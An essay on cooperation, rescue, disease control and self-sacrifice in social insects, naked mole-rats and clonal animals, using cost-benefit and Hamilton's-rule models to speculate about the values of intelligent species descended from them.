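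In *Saving the injured* (2017), Frank, Schmitt and colleagues watched 420 of these raids in Ivory Coast and found that the ants carried their injured home. They typically carried about three ants per raid, or 9 to 15 a day, in colonies that produced only about 13 new workers a day. When the researchers made 60 injured ants walk home alone, 19 died, mostly killed by spiders. Two of 20 healthy ants died walking home alone. The researchers also marked 40 ants that nestmates had carried home and saw 38 of them on later raids, some within an hour. A day after losing two legs, ants could run about as fast as healthy ones.

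Two sulphur compounds from a gland in the injured ant's head trigger the rescue. Workers also carried home healthy ants that researchers had smeared with the gland's contents, and picked up dead ants treated with the synthetic scent. They attacked injured ants from other colonies. They ignored injured nestmates on the way to a raid, when a rescuer would have had to walk back alone or carry the casualty into the fight.

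The Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades* quotes Erik Frank, who led the research, as saying that the ants do not help "out of the goodness of their hearts", because the colony clearly benefits. The benefit alone does not rule out kindness. The ants will also pick up a scented corpse, which is better evidence against kindness because it suggests they are responding to a smell.

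### When saving a worker pays the colony

Workers in such colonies seldom breed, so natural selection acts on their behaviour mainly through its effect on the colony. Rescue helps the colony if

p × V > C

where p is the reduction in the injured ant's chance of dying, V is the number of days it can be expected to work if it lives, and C is the cost of the rescue in lost working days.

Frank and colleagues estimated that each day a worker has a 0.17% chance of losing a limb and a 0.76% chance of dying from other causes. They assumed that a second injury would be fatal. An ant that has survived one injury therefore has a 0.93% chance of dying each day and can expect to live about 108 more days (1/0.0093). Being carried home reduces its risk of dying on the way from 32% to almost nothing. The last two rows of the table are invented for comparison.

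| Injured ant | p | V in days | Working days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ant that nestmates carried | 0.32 | 108 | 35 |
| Ant with a termite clinging to it | 0.50 | 108 | 54 |
| Average injury in a species whose workers live ten more days | 0.32 | 10 | 3 |
| Ant that will never work again | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

If the rescuer also has about 108 days left to live, the average rescue is a net gain unless it raises her own chance of dying by more than about 32 percentage points. The actual burden seems to be tiny, because the column is going home anyway and only about 30% of its members have prey to carry.

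The researchers also estimated that rescue makes a colony 28.7% larger, but this figure is probably too high. In their model, the number of injured survivors for each healthy worker is

f × e / (e + m)

where f is the share of injured ants that get home alive, e is the daily risk of injury (0.0017) and m is the daily risk of death from other causes (0.0076). With rescue, f is 1 and the result is 0.183. Without it, f is 0.68 and the result is 0.124. A colony with 1,000 healthy workers would thus have 1,183 workers in total with rescue and 1,124 without, a difference of about 5%. The paper gives 6.0% for ants that have lost a limb, and reaches 28.7% by assuming that every other kind of injury brings a similar benefit. The injury rate may also be too high, since it relies on raiding parties in which 21% of ants had lost a limb. When the researchers later examined entire colonies, they found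 that only about 5% had. On the other hand, the model leaves out the treatment that injured ants receive once they are home.

The model explains why such rescue is rare. Rescue benefits a colony when animals hunt in groups and return together, many injuries are survivable, and workers live long enough to be worth saving. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, a 2026 study, reports that biologists have found rescue in 25 ant species, out of more than 10,000 known, though few biologists have looked for it. Army ants replace their workers very quickly, so they should gain less from saving one, but Frank and colleagues did not test this prediction.

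Wilson's termites would probably gain a lot, because V would be very high for workers that took years to educate. A colony that ate a scholar with a broken leg would lose far more in education than it gained in food. Wilson's decision to make his termites large and intelligent weakened the biological basis for their duty to be eaten when sick or injured.

### Treating wounds and leaving the worst cases

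Back in the nest, workers hold up an injured ant's leg and lick the wound, sometimes for four minutes at a time. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair (2018) tested whether this helps by cutting two legs off each ant and keeping some of the ants alone on ordinary soil. Within 24 hours, 80% of these ants died, compared with 10% of those that had first spent an hour with their nestmates. On sterilised soil, 20% of untreated ants died, so infection was probably the main danger. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* later showed that Matabele ants can tell when a wound is infected, probably by a change in the injured ant's scent. They treat infected wounds with antimicrobial substances from a gland, which reduces deaths among infected ants by 90%.

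Ants with very severe injuries get almost no help. In the 2018 study, researchers placed injured ants in front of returning columns. Nestmates carried home 45% of those missing two legs, but only one of the 20 missing five. When the researchers put ants missing five legs at the nest entrance, nestmates carried some of them back out within half an hour, and all of these ants later died. Whether an injured ant gets help seems to depend on its own behavior rather than on *triage*, in which rescuers sort casualties by their chances of survival. An ant missing two legs tucks in the rest when a nestmate touches it, which makes it easy to carry, while an ant missing five thrashes about trying to stand until the nestmate moves on. After the researchers added the rescue scent, nestmates tried to pick up these severely injured ants more often but still seldom got them home.

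Florida carpenter ants, *Camponotus floridanus*, lack the antimicrobial gland and sometimes amputate injured legs instead. Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024), in *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, cut workers' legs at the femur (the thigh) or lower down, at the tibia. They then infected the wounds with bacteria and returned the ants to their nestmates. Nestmates bit off the rest of the leg at its base in 21 of the 24 ants with femur injuries. All 21 survived, and the three that kept their legs died. Nestmates never amputated after a tibia injury, but spent longer licking the wound.

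Three deaths are weak evidence on their own, but the researchers also performed amputations themselves. Removing the leg an hour after infection saved ants with femur injuries but not those with tibia injuries. The femur contains most of the muscles that move blood through the leg, so an injury there probably slows the spread of bacteria. After a tibia injury, amputation worked only if the researchers did it immediately, and ants take at least 40 minutes to remove a leg. Without treatment, 40% of infected ants with femur injuries and 15% of those with tibia injuries survived, according to Scimex's *Ants treat each other's wounds and can even do amputations*. With nestmates' help, at least 90% and about 75% survived.

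The ants amputated in 76% of cases when the wound was sterile and 88% when it was infected. They seem to follow a fixed rule based on where the wound is, without checking whether amputation is necessary. The rule probably works well in the wild, because most wounds there get dirty.

### Killing the infected

Ants respond very differently to disease that can spread through the nest. For *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* (2018), Pull and colleagues infected pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* with a fungus that kills its host and then releases spores. Workers detected the infection by smell before it became contagious. They pulled the infected pupae out of their cocoons, bit holes in their bodies and sprayed in poison, which killed both fungus and pupa. Pull and colleagues compare this to the way an immune system destroys infected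 cells.

The same count of working days explains why colonies kill these sick ants but care for amputees. Let s be the chance that a sick ant will recover, and n the average number of nestmates that will die because it stays. If every ant would contribute the same number of working days, the colony gains from killing the sick ant when n > s. If a pupa has a 20% chance of recovery and would otherwise cause the deaths of two nestmates, s is 0.2 and n is 2, so the colony gains by killing it. A missing leg is not contagious, so n is 0 and the colony gains nothing by killing the ant, except perhaps food.

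Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found that sick pupae of the same species help bring about their own deaths. A fatally infected worker pupa changes its scent when adult workers are present, and the workers attack it. When the researchers transferred the scent to healthy pupae, workers attacked those too. Some dying adult ants walk out of the nest, but a pupa can't. By Hamilton's rule, such a signal can evolve easily, because a dying pupa that would have become a sterile worker loses no offspring by signalling.

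Young queens have much more to lose, since each might found a colony. Queen pupae did not give the signal, but they were also much better at containing the fungus, so Dawson and colleagues concluded that they were not cheating and had no fatal infection to signal.

Termites do something similar. Davis and colleagues gave termites a fungal disease and returned them to their nestmates, who groomed them more than usual at first and ate them once they became visibly ill (*Termites shape their collective behavioural response based on stage of infection*, 2018). Wilson's scholar is therefore half right about the sick, but groups the injured with them. A colony gains by destroying members that endanger the others, but it may also gain by nursing members that pose no danger.

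An intelligent species with this history might consider it shameful to hide an illness, and admire a patient who reported a fatal infection and asked to die. Its doctors might see curing and killing as parts of the same job. These views might change once the species had medicines, because a drug that raised s from 0.2 to 0.95 and stopped the infection from spreading would remove the reason for killing.

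### Usefulness and welfare

An amputation can save an ant's life whether or not anyone cares about the ant. Care that depends on a worker's future usefulness to the colony should decline as that usefulness declines, and stop when the worker can contribute nothing more. Concern for individual welfare can continue after that point. A hospice nurse makes patients comfortable although they will never work again, and would not accept that a healthy newcomer made up for neglecting one of them.

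To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare animals that were equally badly off but differed in how useful they were likely to be. *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* (2016) comes close to such a test. It concerns worker ants caught in the sand pits of antlions, a type of insect larva. Nestmates often dig out a trapped ant at some risk to themselves, but they were less likely to help ants that carbon dioxide had nearly killed. As the title indicates, though, this may be because the dying ants didn't call for help.

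In the scent experiment, ants that had lost five legs could hardly be useful again, yet nestmates tried to lift them more often when they had the scent that prompts rescue. The rescuers therefore don't seem to be judging either usefulness or welfare. Selection has matched help to usefulness largely through the victims' scent and behaviour, which attract help when the victim can recover and usually don't when it can't.

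Help would be a more convincing sign of concern if it changed with the victim's needs even when the usual scent was absent and the colony had nothing to gain. Suppose an old worker was stuck somewhere too hot, was not infectious and could never work again. If a nestmate kept returning to move that particular ant somewhere cooler, even after researchers had given the colony a healthy replacement, the ant's usefulness as a worker would be a poor explanation for the help. The researchers would also have to rule out some other simple cue, such as the smell of an overheated ant.

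An older observation is weak evidence for this. According to *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, John Lubbock reported in 1882 that black ants took crippled workers into the nest, where they could live in safety. But he did not show that these workers were useless, and a lame ant may still be able to tend larvae.

Intelligent descendants of these ants might feel a strong pull to help anyone who called for it, but feel that they ought to keep quiet when badly injured themselves. They could discover that those who kept quiet also suffered. This would trouble them if they had come to care about the injured, but not if they only felt compelled to answer a call.

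### Naked mole-rats: colony life in a mammal

Ants and termites are both insects, so they can't show whether insect ancestry or colony life matters more for such behaviour. The naked mole-rat, a nearly hairless rodent from East Africa, lives in colonies much like theirs. Jennifer Jarvis described it as eusocial in *Eusociality in a Mammal* (1981), two years after Wilson's lecture. A colony usually has several dozen members and sometimes more than 200. One female, the queen, breeds with one or a few males, while the others dig tunnels, find food, defend the burrow and look after her pups.

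In lectures during the 1970s, the biologist Richard Alexander reasoned from termites that a mammal could evolve sterile helpers if it lived in a safe, expandable nest close to plenty of food, perhaps a burrow among large underground tubers. After one lecture, a listener told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat. The rough match between his prediction and a real animal suggests that living conditions can produce insect-like colonies even in animals with a very different ancestry.

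Some of the habits that Ruse and Wilson used to illustrate an alien morality have also evolved in a mammal, the naked mole-rat. Naked mole-rats live in the dark, often mate with close relatives and eat one another's faeces. In *Responses to Pup Vocalizations in Subordinate Naked Mole-Rats*, Watarai and colleagues (2018) found that workers paid more attention to the cries of pups after eating a pregnant queen's faeces, which contain the hormone oestradiol. The queen's hormones thus help make other females care for her young.

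Naked mole-rats only partly resemble Wilson's selfless termites. The queen's presence keeps workers from breeding, but they are not permanently sterile. She shoves them about, and when she dies several females may fight to replace her, sometimes to the death. An intelligent descendant might be devoted to the colony and also strongly want to rule it. High relatedness may explain some of the devotion. Reeve and colleagues (1990) estimated relatedness within colonies at 0.81, a result of generations of inbreeding, although later research found less inbreeding in some populations. But Damaraland mole-rats, which avoid mating with close relatives, also live in colonies with one breeding female, and Burland and colleagues (2002) estimated their relatedness at 0.46, about the same as ordinary siblings.

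Naked mole-rats have also kept some mammalian features. The queen nurses her own pups, and workers keep them warm and carry them out of danger. In *Cultural Transmission of Vocal Dialect in the Naked Mole-Rat* (2021), Barker and colleagues showed that each colony has its own version of a greeting chirp, and that pups moved to another colony early in life learn that colony's version. Membership therefore depends partly on learning as well as kinship. Colonies are hostile to outsiders and may kill them.

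Even if Wilson's caveat were correct and every civilisation had to descend from something like a mammal, one's ancestors might have lived as mole-rats do, under a queen who did all the breeding. Such a civilisation's values could be very unlike ours.

It is much less clear whether mole-rats care about one another's welfare. They can live for more than 30 years, so a worker with an injured foot may have decades of digging left and should be well worth nursing. Nobody seems to have studied care of the injured in mole-rats as systematically as Frank and colleagues did in ants. The most informative test would be how a colony treats an old worker that can no longer dig or carry pups. If its companions kept it warm and brought it food, colony life would look compatible with concern for the individual, at least in a mammal. If they left it to die, that would be harder to interpret, because many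 mammals that live in ordinary families do the same.

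## Insect colonies that decide as one mind

Darwin's bee-like people and Wilson's termite scholar are individual insects that can think. Alternatively, each insect might stay simple while the colony did the thinking. The colonies would then be the beings with values, and asking whether the ants in one care about a crippled worker would be like asking whether a person's blood cells care about one another. The best evidence that a colony can do anything like thinking comes from honeybees searching for a home.

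### How a swarm chooses a nest

When a honeybee colony divides in spring, the old queen's swarm of several thousand workers clusters nearby for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees look for a hollow to live in. The search goes like this:

1. A scout that finds a promising hollow returns to the cluster and advertises it with a waggle dance, as foragers do with food. She dances more intensely for a better site.
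2. Other scouts follow her dance, inspect the hollow and, if they find it suitable, dance for it too.
3. Every scout stops dancing after a while, however good her site is, as *The neglected bee trees* notes. Poor sites attract few new dancers, so support for them dies out.
4. Scouts also butt dancers with their heads while giving a brief buzz, the *stop signal*. A dancer that receives several of these usually gives up.
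5. Once enough scouts support one site, a number that biologists call a *quorum*, they make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. The swarm then flies to its new home.

Most of the bees never visit any site, and most of the others visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Groups of dancers compete over the candidate sites, so no bee has to compare them all.

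In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley et al. (2011) investigated which scouts send stop signals to which dancers. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest sites and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then recorded the dances. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. At least 46 bees gave the 213 signals, so a few unusually active individuals cannot explain the difference. Once a swarm had decided, scouts sent stop signals to dancers of both colours about equally, which probably helps to gather all the scouts before the swarm leaves.

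Two more swarms had only one box to consider. Before the decision, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but both comparisons suggest that scouts use the signal mainly against rivals.

Targeting rivals helps because two equally good sites can leave a swarm stuck, and a swarm whose scouts lead it toward both may break up in the air. A model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* shows how stop signals can end the deadlock. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and U the share committed to neither. Then

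change in A = γU + ρUA − αA − βAB

Uncommitted scouts discover site A for themselves at rate γ or follow its dancers there at rate ρ. Its supporters lose interest at rate α, and stop signals from B's supporters make them give up at rate β. If the sites are equally good, the equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged, and subtracting it gives

change in (A − B) = (ρU − α)(A − B)

A site that gets slightly ahead will therefore increase its lead only if ρU is greater than α. The stop signals cancel out of this second equation because both sites lose scouts at the same rate, βAB, but they still affect the result by returning scouts to the uncommitted group, which increases U. The site with more dancers then recruits more of these scouts.

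Suppose γ and ρ are both 2 and α is 0.5. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 46% of scouts committed to each site and 8% uncommitted. ρU is then 0.16, which is less than α, so any lead shrinks. With stop signals at β = 10, the two sides balance at 30% each, with 40% uncommitted. ρU is then 0.80, which is more than α, so any lead grows until one site wins. Seeley et al. found that stop signals would not end the deadlock if scouts gave them to all dancers alike.

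Similarly, in some models of decision-making in primate brains, groups of neurons accumulate evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. Seeley et al. suggest that brains and swarms may have evolved this arrangement separately because it is reliable.

### Colonies that choose more consistently than single ants

Small ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also choose nests collectively, but a lone worker can choose one too, so researchers can test a colony and a single ant on the same decision.

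One test uses a decoy. Suppose you are choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby, and you are then shown a third that is as far away as the first but costs more. You have no reason to take the third flat, and it changes nothing about the other two, but it makes the first look like a bargain. People and many other animals change their preferences in such cases, which suggests that they judge options by comparing them with the alternatives.

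In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave *Temnothorax* ants a difficult choice between two nests. Isolated ants switched their preference between the two after encountering an unattractive decoy nest, but whole colonies kept the same preferences with or without the decoy. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an earlier experiment with 26 colonies, which split about equally between two nests. Adding a decoy, such as a nest resembling one of the two but with an even brighter interior, had no effect. (These ants prefer the dark.)

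Sasaki and Pratt attribute the colonies' consistency to spreading the decision among many ants. A lone ant has to visit all the nests, so the contrast between them can mislead her. In a colony, many ants each know only one nest and recruit others to it more quickly if it is good. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) write in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that lone ants choose less well among eight nests than between two, and that colonies are less prone to this problem.

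According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose better than single ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but worse when the choice was easy. A colony relies on ants recruiting other ants, so it can build up support for a poor nest before many of its members have found the good one. A single ant that has seen both nests avoids this problem when the difference is obvious.

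### Chorost's colonies of linked larvae

Choosing a nest is a single task that ends within days. In *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), the science writer Michael Chorost asks whether colonies could acquire language and technology even if each insect's brain remained too small for serious thought. His first answer is no, because language requires a large store of words and facts that lasts but can also change. Ants share information through scent trails, which evaporate, and he sees no way for physically separate insects to keep long-term memories for the whole colony.

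He then suggests that larvae could do it, since they stay in place. On another planet, their feet and antennae might push through the wax walls between them and form connections like the synapses between neurons. In some colonies on Earth, larvae digest food that the workers cannot, and the workers feed on the result. Chorost imagines larvae like these, which act as the colony's stomach, exchanging signals about digestion at first and gradually becoming its brain. He sets this on GJ 832c, a planet whose existence astronomers have since questioned. Colonies in its hot, cold and temperate zones would gain by trading water, nectar and fungus. Those that remembered their partners and prices would do best, and their trading signals might develop into language. Chorost calls this a just-so story and claims only that it is possible.

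Several of Chorost's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, while an average ant colony has only a few thousand members. In reply, Chorost assumed that language needs as many synapses as a human brain has, which he puts at 700 trillion. If each larva had 2,000 connections, the colony would need 350 billion larvae. He calculated that these would fit, with their workers and tunnels, into a sphere 413 feet (126 metres) across. The calculation does not cover how the workers would feed so many larvae or keep them cool.

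Chorost does not address the problem that larvae grow up. A honeybee larva finishes feeding and starts to turn into an adult within about a week, and any memories that depended on its connections would be lost. The colony would need larvae that never matured, and selection would favour these only if each contributed more than the worker it could have become.

Another reader proposed doing without physical connections. If insects could recognise one another, each might respond more to some nestmates than to others, and these preferences would store information as synapses do. Chorost answered that signals in a dense mass of larvae would drown one another out, which is less of a problem for insects that can walk up to one another. Other readers suggested that colonies could keep records as scent patterns or marks on the nest walls, and he welcomed these ideas as a form of writing. Human societies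 also consist of separate members and remember a great deal through records, although each human can also think.

Chorost found it harder to answer the objection that a colony has no body. He accepts the theory that language evolved from brain functions for moving and handling things, and a colony cannot pick up a hammer. He hinted at a solution based on parasites that control insects' brains, but did not explain it.

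One reader also objected that insects have existed for some 480 million years without producing a civilisation, while mammals needed far less time. But ants and termites are only about 150 million years old, and only one of the thousands of mammal species has produced a civilisation. Another reader thought a hive mind would lack the variety of opinion that leads to new ideas. But swarms rely on scouts supporting different nest sites at first, and colonies could differ from one another as much as people do.

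### What a colony might value

A person loses millions of skin cells a day without mourning them, and an intelligent colony might regard its dead workers the same way. It might send a thousand of them to die in a flood as readily as a person has a bad tooth pulled. If it carried injured workers home, as Matabele ants do, it would be healing its own body. A human visitor who mistook each worker for a whole individual might wrongly conclude that the species cared nothing for individuals. James Marshall, a computer scientist and one of Seeley's co-authors, told Inside Science that social insects are like the cells of a body and that their interests are the same as the group's.

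The colony's ethics would concern other colonies. Strong honeybee colonies often rob weak ones of their honey, so the descendants might have detailed views about theft. They might have fewer views about duties to their offspring. A honeybee colony reproduces by dividing. Selection has favoured a division in which most workers leave with the swarm and neither colony helps the other afterwards, even though most new swarms die in their first winter.

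Division would also complicate responsibility. The larvae stay behind in the old nest, so if they held the memories, as in Chorost's story, the swarm would start with none. If the workers held them, both halves might remember making the same promise, and the species would need a rule about which half had to keep it.

Whether these colonies cared about one another's welfare would depend on how they lived. Colonies that met only to fight over honey would benefit from predicting one another's moves but gain little from sympathy. Trade would give them reasons to be honest, though a colony could trade reliably without minding if its partner starved. Concern would be more likely to develop if parent colonies kept feeding their young swarms through the winter.

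### Whether the colony is one individual

The comparison with a body is weakest where the members' interests diverge. The cells of a body have the same genes, apart from occasional mutations, but honeybee workers differ genetically and destroy one another's eggs. The colony could still count as an individual despite this conflict, because bodies contain conflict too. Cancer cells multiply and harm the body, and the immune system destroys many of them. An intelligent colony might regard an egg-laying worker as a kind of tumour.

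Marshall's claim fits the choice of a nest very well. Every bee in a swarm does best if the whole swarm and its queen reach one good hollow, and a scout gains nothing extra if her own site wins. This shared interest may be why a swarm resembles a brain when it looks for a home. The claim fits poorly when honeybees compete with their relatives over whose sons the colony will raise. If a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, many workers start laying eggs, and the colony dies out.

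Making choices does not require values, either. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no nervous system, chooses between foods, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that its preferences change when it has more options. Consistency is a poor test of values, since people certainly have values and yet change their preferences when a decoy option is added. A colony's preference for dark nests has effects like those of an evaluative tendency, but there may be nothing that feels that preference.

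Colonies can adjust such preferences. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies first chose between nests that differed only in the size of their entrance. Afterwards, 17 preferred a nest with a small entrance to a dark one, up from 10. Another 28 colonies chose between nests that differed only in light, and the number preferring the dark nest rose from 16 to 19. The second change is too small to mean much, but the first suggests that a colony can learn to give a feature more weight.

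To make a reflective judgement, the colony would also have to ask whether its own preference for small entrances was a good one. Chorost includes this ability to think about one's own thinking in his definition of intelligence. A swarm shows no sign of it, because the scouts' dances refer to hollows and never to how the swarm chooses between them.

A colony that did become able to reflect might learn that its own workers could suffer, a problem people do not have with their skin cells. A honeybee worker has a brain of about a million neurons and may be able to feel. According to *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, a single *Temnothorax* worker can make the colony's whole decision if it can reach all the options in time. A skin cell can do nothing comparable. If the colony already cared about the suffering of other colonies, it would have some reason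 to ask whether a worker's suffering mattered too.

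## Clonal organisms: when relatives are genetically identical

Honeybee workers differ genetically, but in some animal groups all members have the same genes, as the cells of a body do. If such animals became intelligent, they might see the death of one member as a small loss as long as enough others survived.

### Hamilton's rule with r at 1

Between clones, r is 1, so Hamilton's rule (rb > c) becomes b > c. An animal that dies to save relatives whose prospects are as good as its own breaks even if it saves 1/r of them, which is two full siblings or one clone. Selection therefore favours dying to save three siblings or two clones.

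Animals seldom have equal prospects of reproducing. Suppose an old animal can expect two more offspring, and can die to save a young one that can expect three. If they are clones, the gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. If they are ordinary siblings, the gain is halved to 1.5, and selection favours the old one saving itself.

A species that evolved under these conditions might care little which of two equally promising clones survived. Its members would also have no genetic reason to put their own children first, because a mother's relatedness to her daughter, her niece and her cousin's grandchild would always be 1. She would have no conflict of the kind Trivers described with any of them.

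Clonal people would find it harder to develop sympathy for outsiders. In a sexual species, relatedness declines gradually from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, but at the edge of a clone it drops from 1 to 0. Darwin thought that human sympathy had spread from the family to the tribe and then to the nation. Clonal people would have no distant cousins to make the first steps beyond the family easier. They could still trade with outsiders and keep promises to them, since exchanging favours does not depend on kinship.

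These predictions assume that the population includes outsiders. If it were all one clone, there would be no rival genes for selection to favour the clone's genes over. The predictions also assume that a rescue increases the number of survivors. If a nest of clones has room for only a hundred animals, a rescued one may just take another's place, in which case the benefit, b, is zero.

### Asexual animals that live alone

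Reproducing without sex does not make an animal altruistic. Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss. Biologists have never confirmed a male, and the females lay eggs that develop without fertilisation. Bdelloids do not live in families, and when their moss dries out they dry out too and can be carried away by the wind, so a mother and her young may end up far apart. A bdelloid therefore has little chance to help its clones, and selection does little to favour altruism. Its intelligent descendants could be quite selfish, though they could also be free of sexual jealousy because they would have no mates to guard.

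### Soldier aphids and intruders

Many aphids live crowded together with their clones. In *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, a female produced by sexual reproduction settles on a poplar's leaf stalk, which swells around her to form a hollow called a gall. She and her descendants then fill the gall by reproducing without sex. *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae* (Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues, 2002) reports that between a quarter and a half of the occupants are soldiers, young aphids that attack predators and push waste out of the gall. Most of these soldiers probably die without leaving offspring.

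Soldiers have evolved at least 17 times in aphids, so high relatedness seems to make sacrifice easier to evolve. But if high relatedness were enough, nearly all aphids that live among their clones would have soldiers, and *Patrolling and Cleaning*, a 2025 study, counts only about 80 social species among more than 5,100 aphids. Part of the reason may be that most aphids have no home worth defending. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* (Pike, Whitfield and Foster, 2007) compared three species that live in galls. *P. spyrothecae*, which has highly specialised soldiers, spent the longest in its galls, and a species without soldiers spent the shortest.

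Protecting some aphids in a gall does more to spread their shared genes than protecting others, even when all are clones. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* reports that soldiers gather around the opening, while mature aphids, which have the best prospects of reproducing, stay in the safest part. *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system* reports that soldiers of another species clean when young and fight when old. A people descended from these aphids might believe all clones matter equally and still send the old to war before the young.

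A gall can contain aphids from outside the founder's clone. Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001), in *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies*, studied seven galls of the American species *P. obesinymphae*, in which an average of 41% of the aphids came from elsewhere. They put fruit-fly larvae into galls as stand-ins for predators to see which aphids would fight. The intruders tended to avoid risky defence and matured faster, which would let them breed sooner. An aphid from a clone that produces soldiers can therefore behave selfishly in another clone's gall, as Hamilton's rule predicts when its relatedness to the residents is 0.

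Johnson and colleagues measured this mixing in *P. spyrothecae*. They caught very few moving aphids in sticky traps around galls in England, and estimated from these catches that intruders made up 0.68% of a gall's population on average. Genetic tests on 277 aphids from 13 galls, mostly in Italy, gave an average of 10.4%, ranging from 0 to 59%. The difference could be due to the sites, or to intruders breeding once inside the galls.

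If a share m of the aphids in a gall are intruders, and a native helps its neighbours without telling natives from intruders, its average relatedness to them is 1 − m, so it would have to save 1/(1 − m) neighbours to balance its own death.

| Gall | Share of intruders | Average r for a native | Lives that balance a certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. spyrothecae*, average from traps | 0.68% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
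| *P. spyrothecae*, average from genetic tests | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| *P. obesinymphae*, average | 41% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *P. spyrothecae*, most mixed gall | 59% | 0.41 | 2.4 |

An aphid born in the most mixed gall would be less closely related to its average neighbour than a person is to a brother or sister. Both species still have soldiers, so some mixing does not prevent self-sacrifice from evolving.

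Most aphids seem unable to recognise intruders, even though natives might be expected to throw them out. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* (2025) found that relatedness did not affect which aphids an attacker challenged for a feeding site, and reports very little evidence that aphids can tell clones from non-clones in any situation. Pea aphids may be an exception, since *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* (2021) reports that they respond to the difference. An intruder could change its behaviour without recognising anyone, for example if leaving its own gall was enough to make it stop fighting. Clonal people would need some way to identify outsiders before they could treat them differently, and most aphids have not evolved one.

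### A wasp that kills most of its brothers

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* commonly lays one male and one female egg in a moth egg. Each wasp egg then divides into many embryos, which can number more than 2,000 according to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*. The larvae grow up inside the caterpillar and eat it. Some become sterile soldiers with large jaws and protect their clones by attacking competitors.

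Female soldiers also kill most of their brothers, who are not their clones. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* (2019) argues that this benefits even the genes of the males that die. Many of the females mate with males from the same caterpillar, and one male can fertilise many females, so a few surviving males are enough. Each death also leaves more food for the females that will carry the male clone's genes. In the paper's model, the best proportion of males to kill is about 94–98%, which agrees well with field data.

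If the model is right, it makes no difference to a male's genes whether he or another male of his clone survives. Intelligent males of such a species might accept a lottery in which nearly all of them died, and be alarmed only if none of them would survive.

Other evidence from the wasp fits the theory less well. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) paired each soldier with a developing embryo of the opposite sex and watched them for an hour. In 244 trials, soldiers of both sexes were more likely to bite closer relatives, the reverse of what theory and an earlier experiment had suggested. Dunn and colleagues think this may be a side effect of the way soldiers detect other species. The experiment varied relatedness between brothers and sisters, so it does not test how clones treat one another, but it suggests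 that relatedness alone may not predict an animal's behaviour.

### Clonal ants that execute their nestmates

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, has no queens. All the workers can lay eggs that develop without fertilisation, and relatedness within a colony is about 0.99. Yet workers sometimes drag a nestmate outside, hold her down by the legs and bite and sting her, often until she dies, which can take days.

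Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) investigated policing in the ant then called *Cerapachys biroi* in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*. A colony alternates between about 18 days of laying eggs and 16 days of raiding other ants' nests to feed its larvae. Larvae normally shut down the adults' ovaries, so all the ants stop laying together. A 2026 study, *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect*, identified a scent from the larvae that stops adults laying.

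Teseo and colleagues dissected 201 victims and found that 92.5% were of an especially fertile type that makes up only about 5% of a normal colony. About 85% of the attacks they could date took place in the raiding phase, when no ant should be breeding. The victims' ovaries were as active as those of ants in the laying phase. In genetic tests of eight colonies, the victims did not differ from their attackers, so they were not outsiders exploiting the colony.

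Honeybee workers can gain genetically by replacing a nephew with a brother, but the clonal ants have no such motive. Their killings make sense if an ant that lays out of turn does more harm than good. Let V be the number of offspring she would add, and D the number the colony would lose because she disrupted its cycle. An attacker has the same relatedness, r, to all of them, so selection favours killing when

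rD > rV

The r cancels, leaving D > V. However closely related the ants are, they gain by removing a nestmate if the colony loses more offspring because of her than she produces. Nobody has quantified D for these ants. Teseo and colleagues infer that the cycle is valuable from the fact that colonies of ants that ignore it have not displaced the others, even though such ants could lay eggs more often.

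In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Kronauer compares the killings to the immune system's removal of cancer cells. The comparison fits because the victim, like a cancer cell, has nothing to gain genetically by breeding out of turn. Her body has failed to respond to a signal. Most victims probably differ from their nestmates in which genes are active rather than in the genes themselves, since harmful mutations are unlikely to arise so often. A follow-up, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), concluded that breeding alone does not provoke the attacks.

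Identical genes therefore do not guarantee peace. Clones can still differ in age, health and experience, and one can damage the group by mistake. An intelligent clonal species might have almost no crime in the human sense and still harshly punish members who behave differently from the group.

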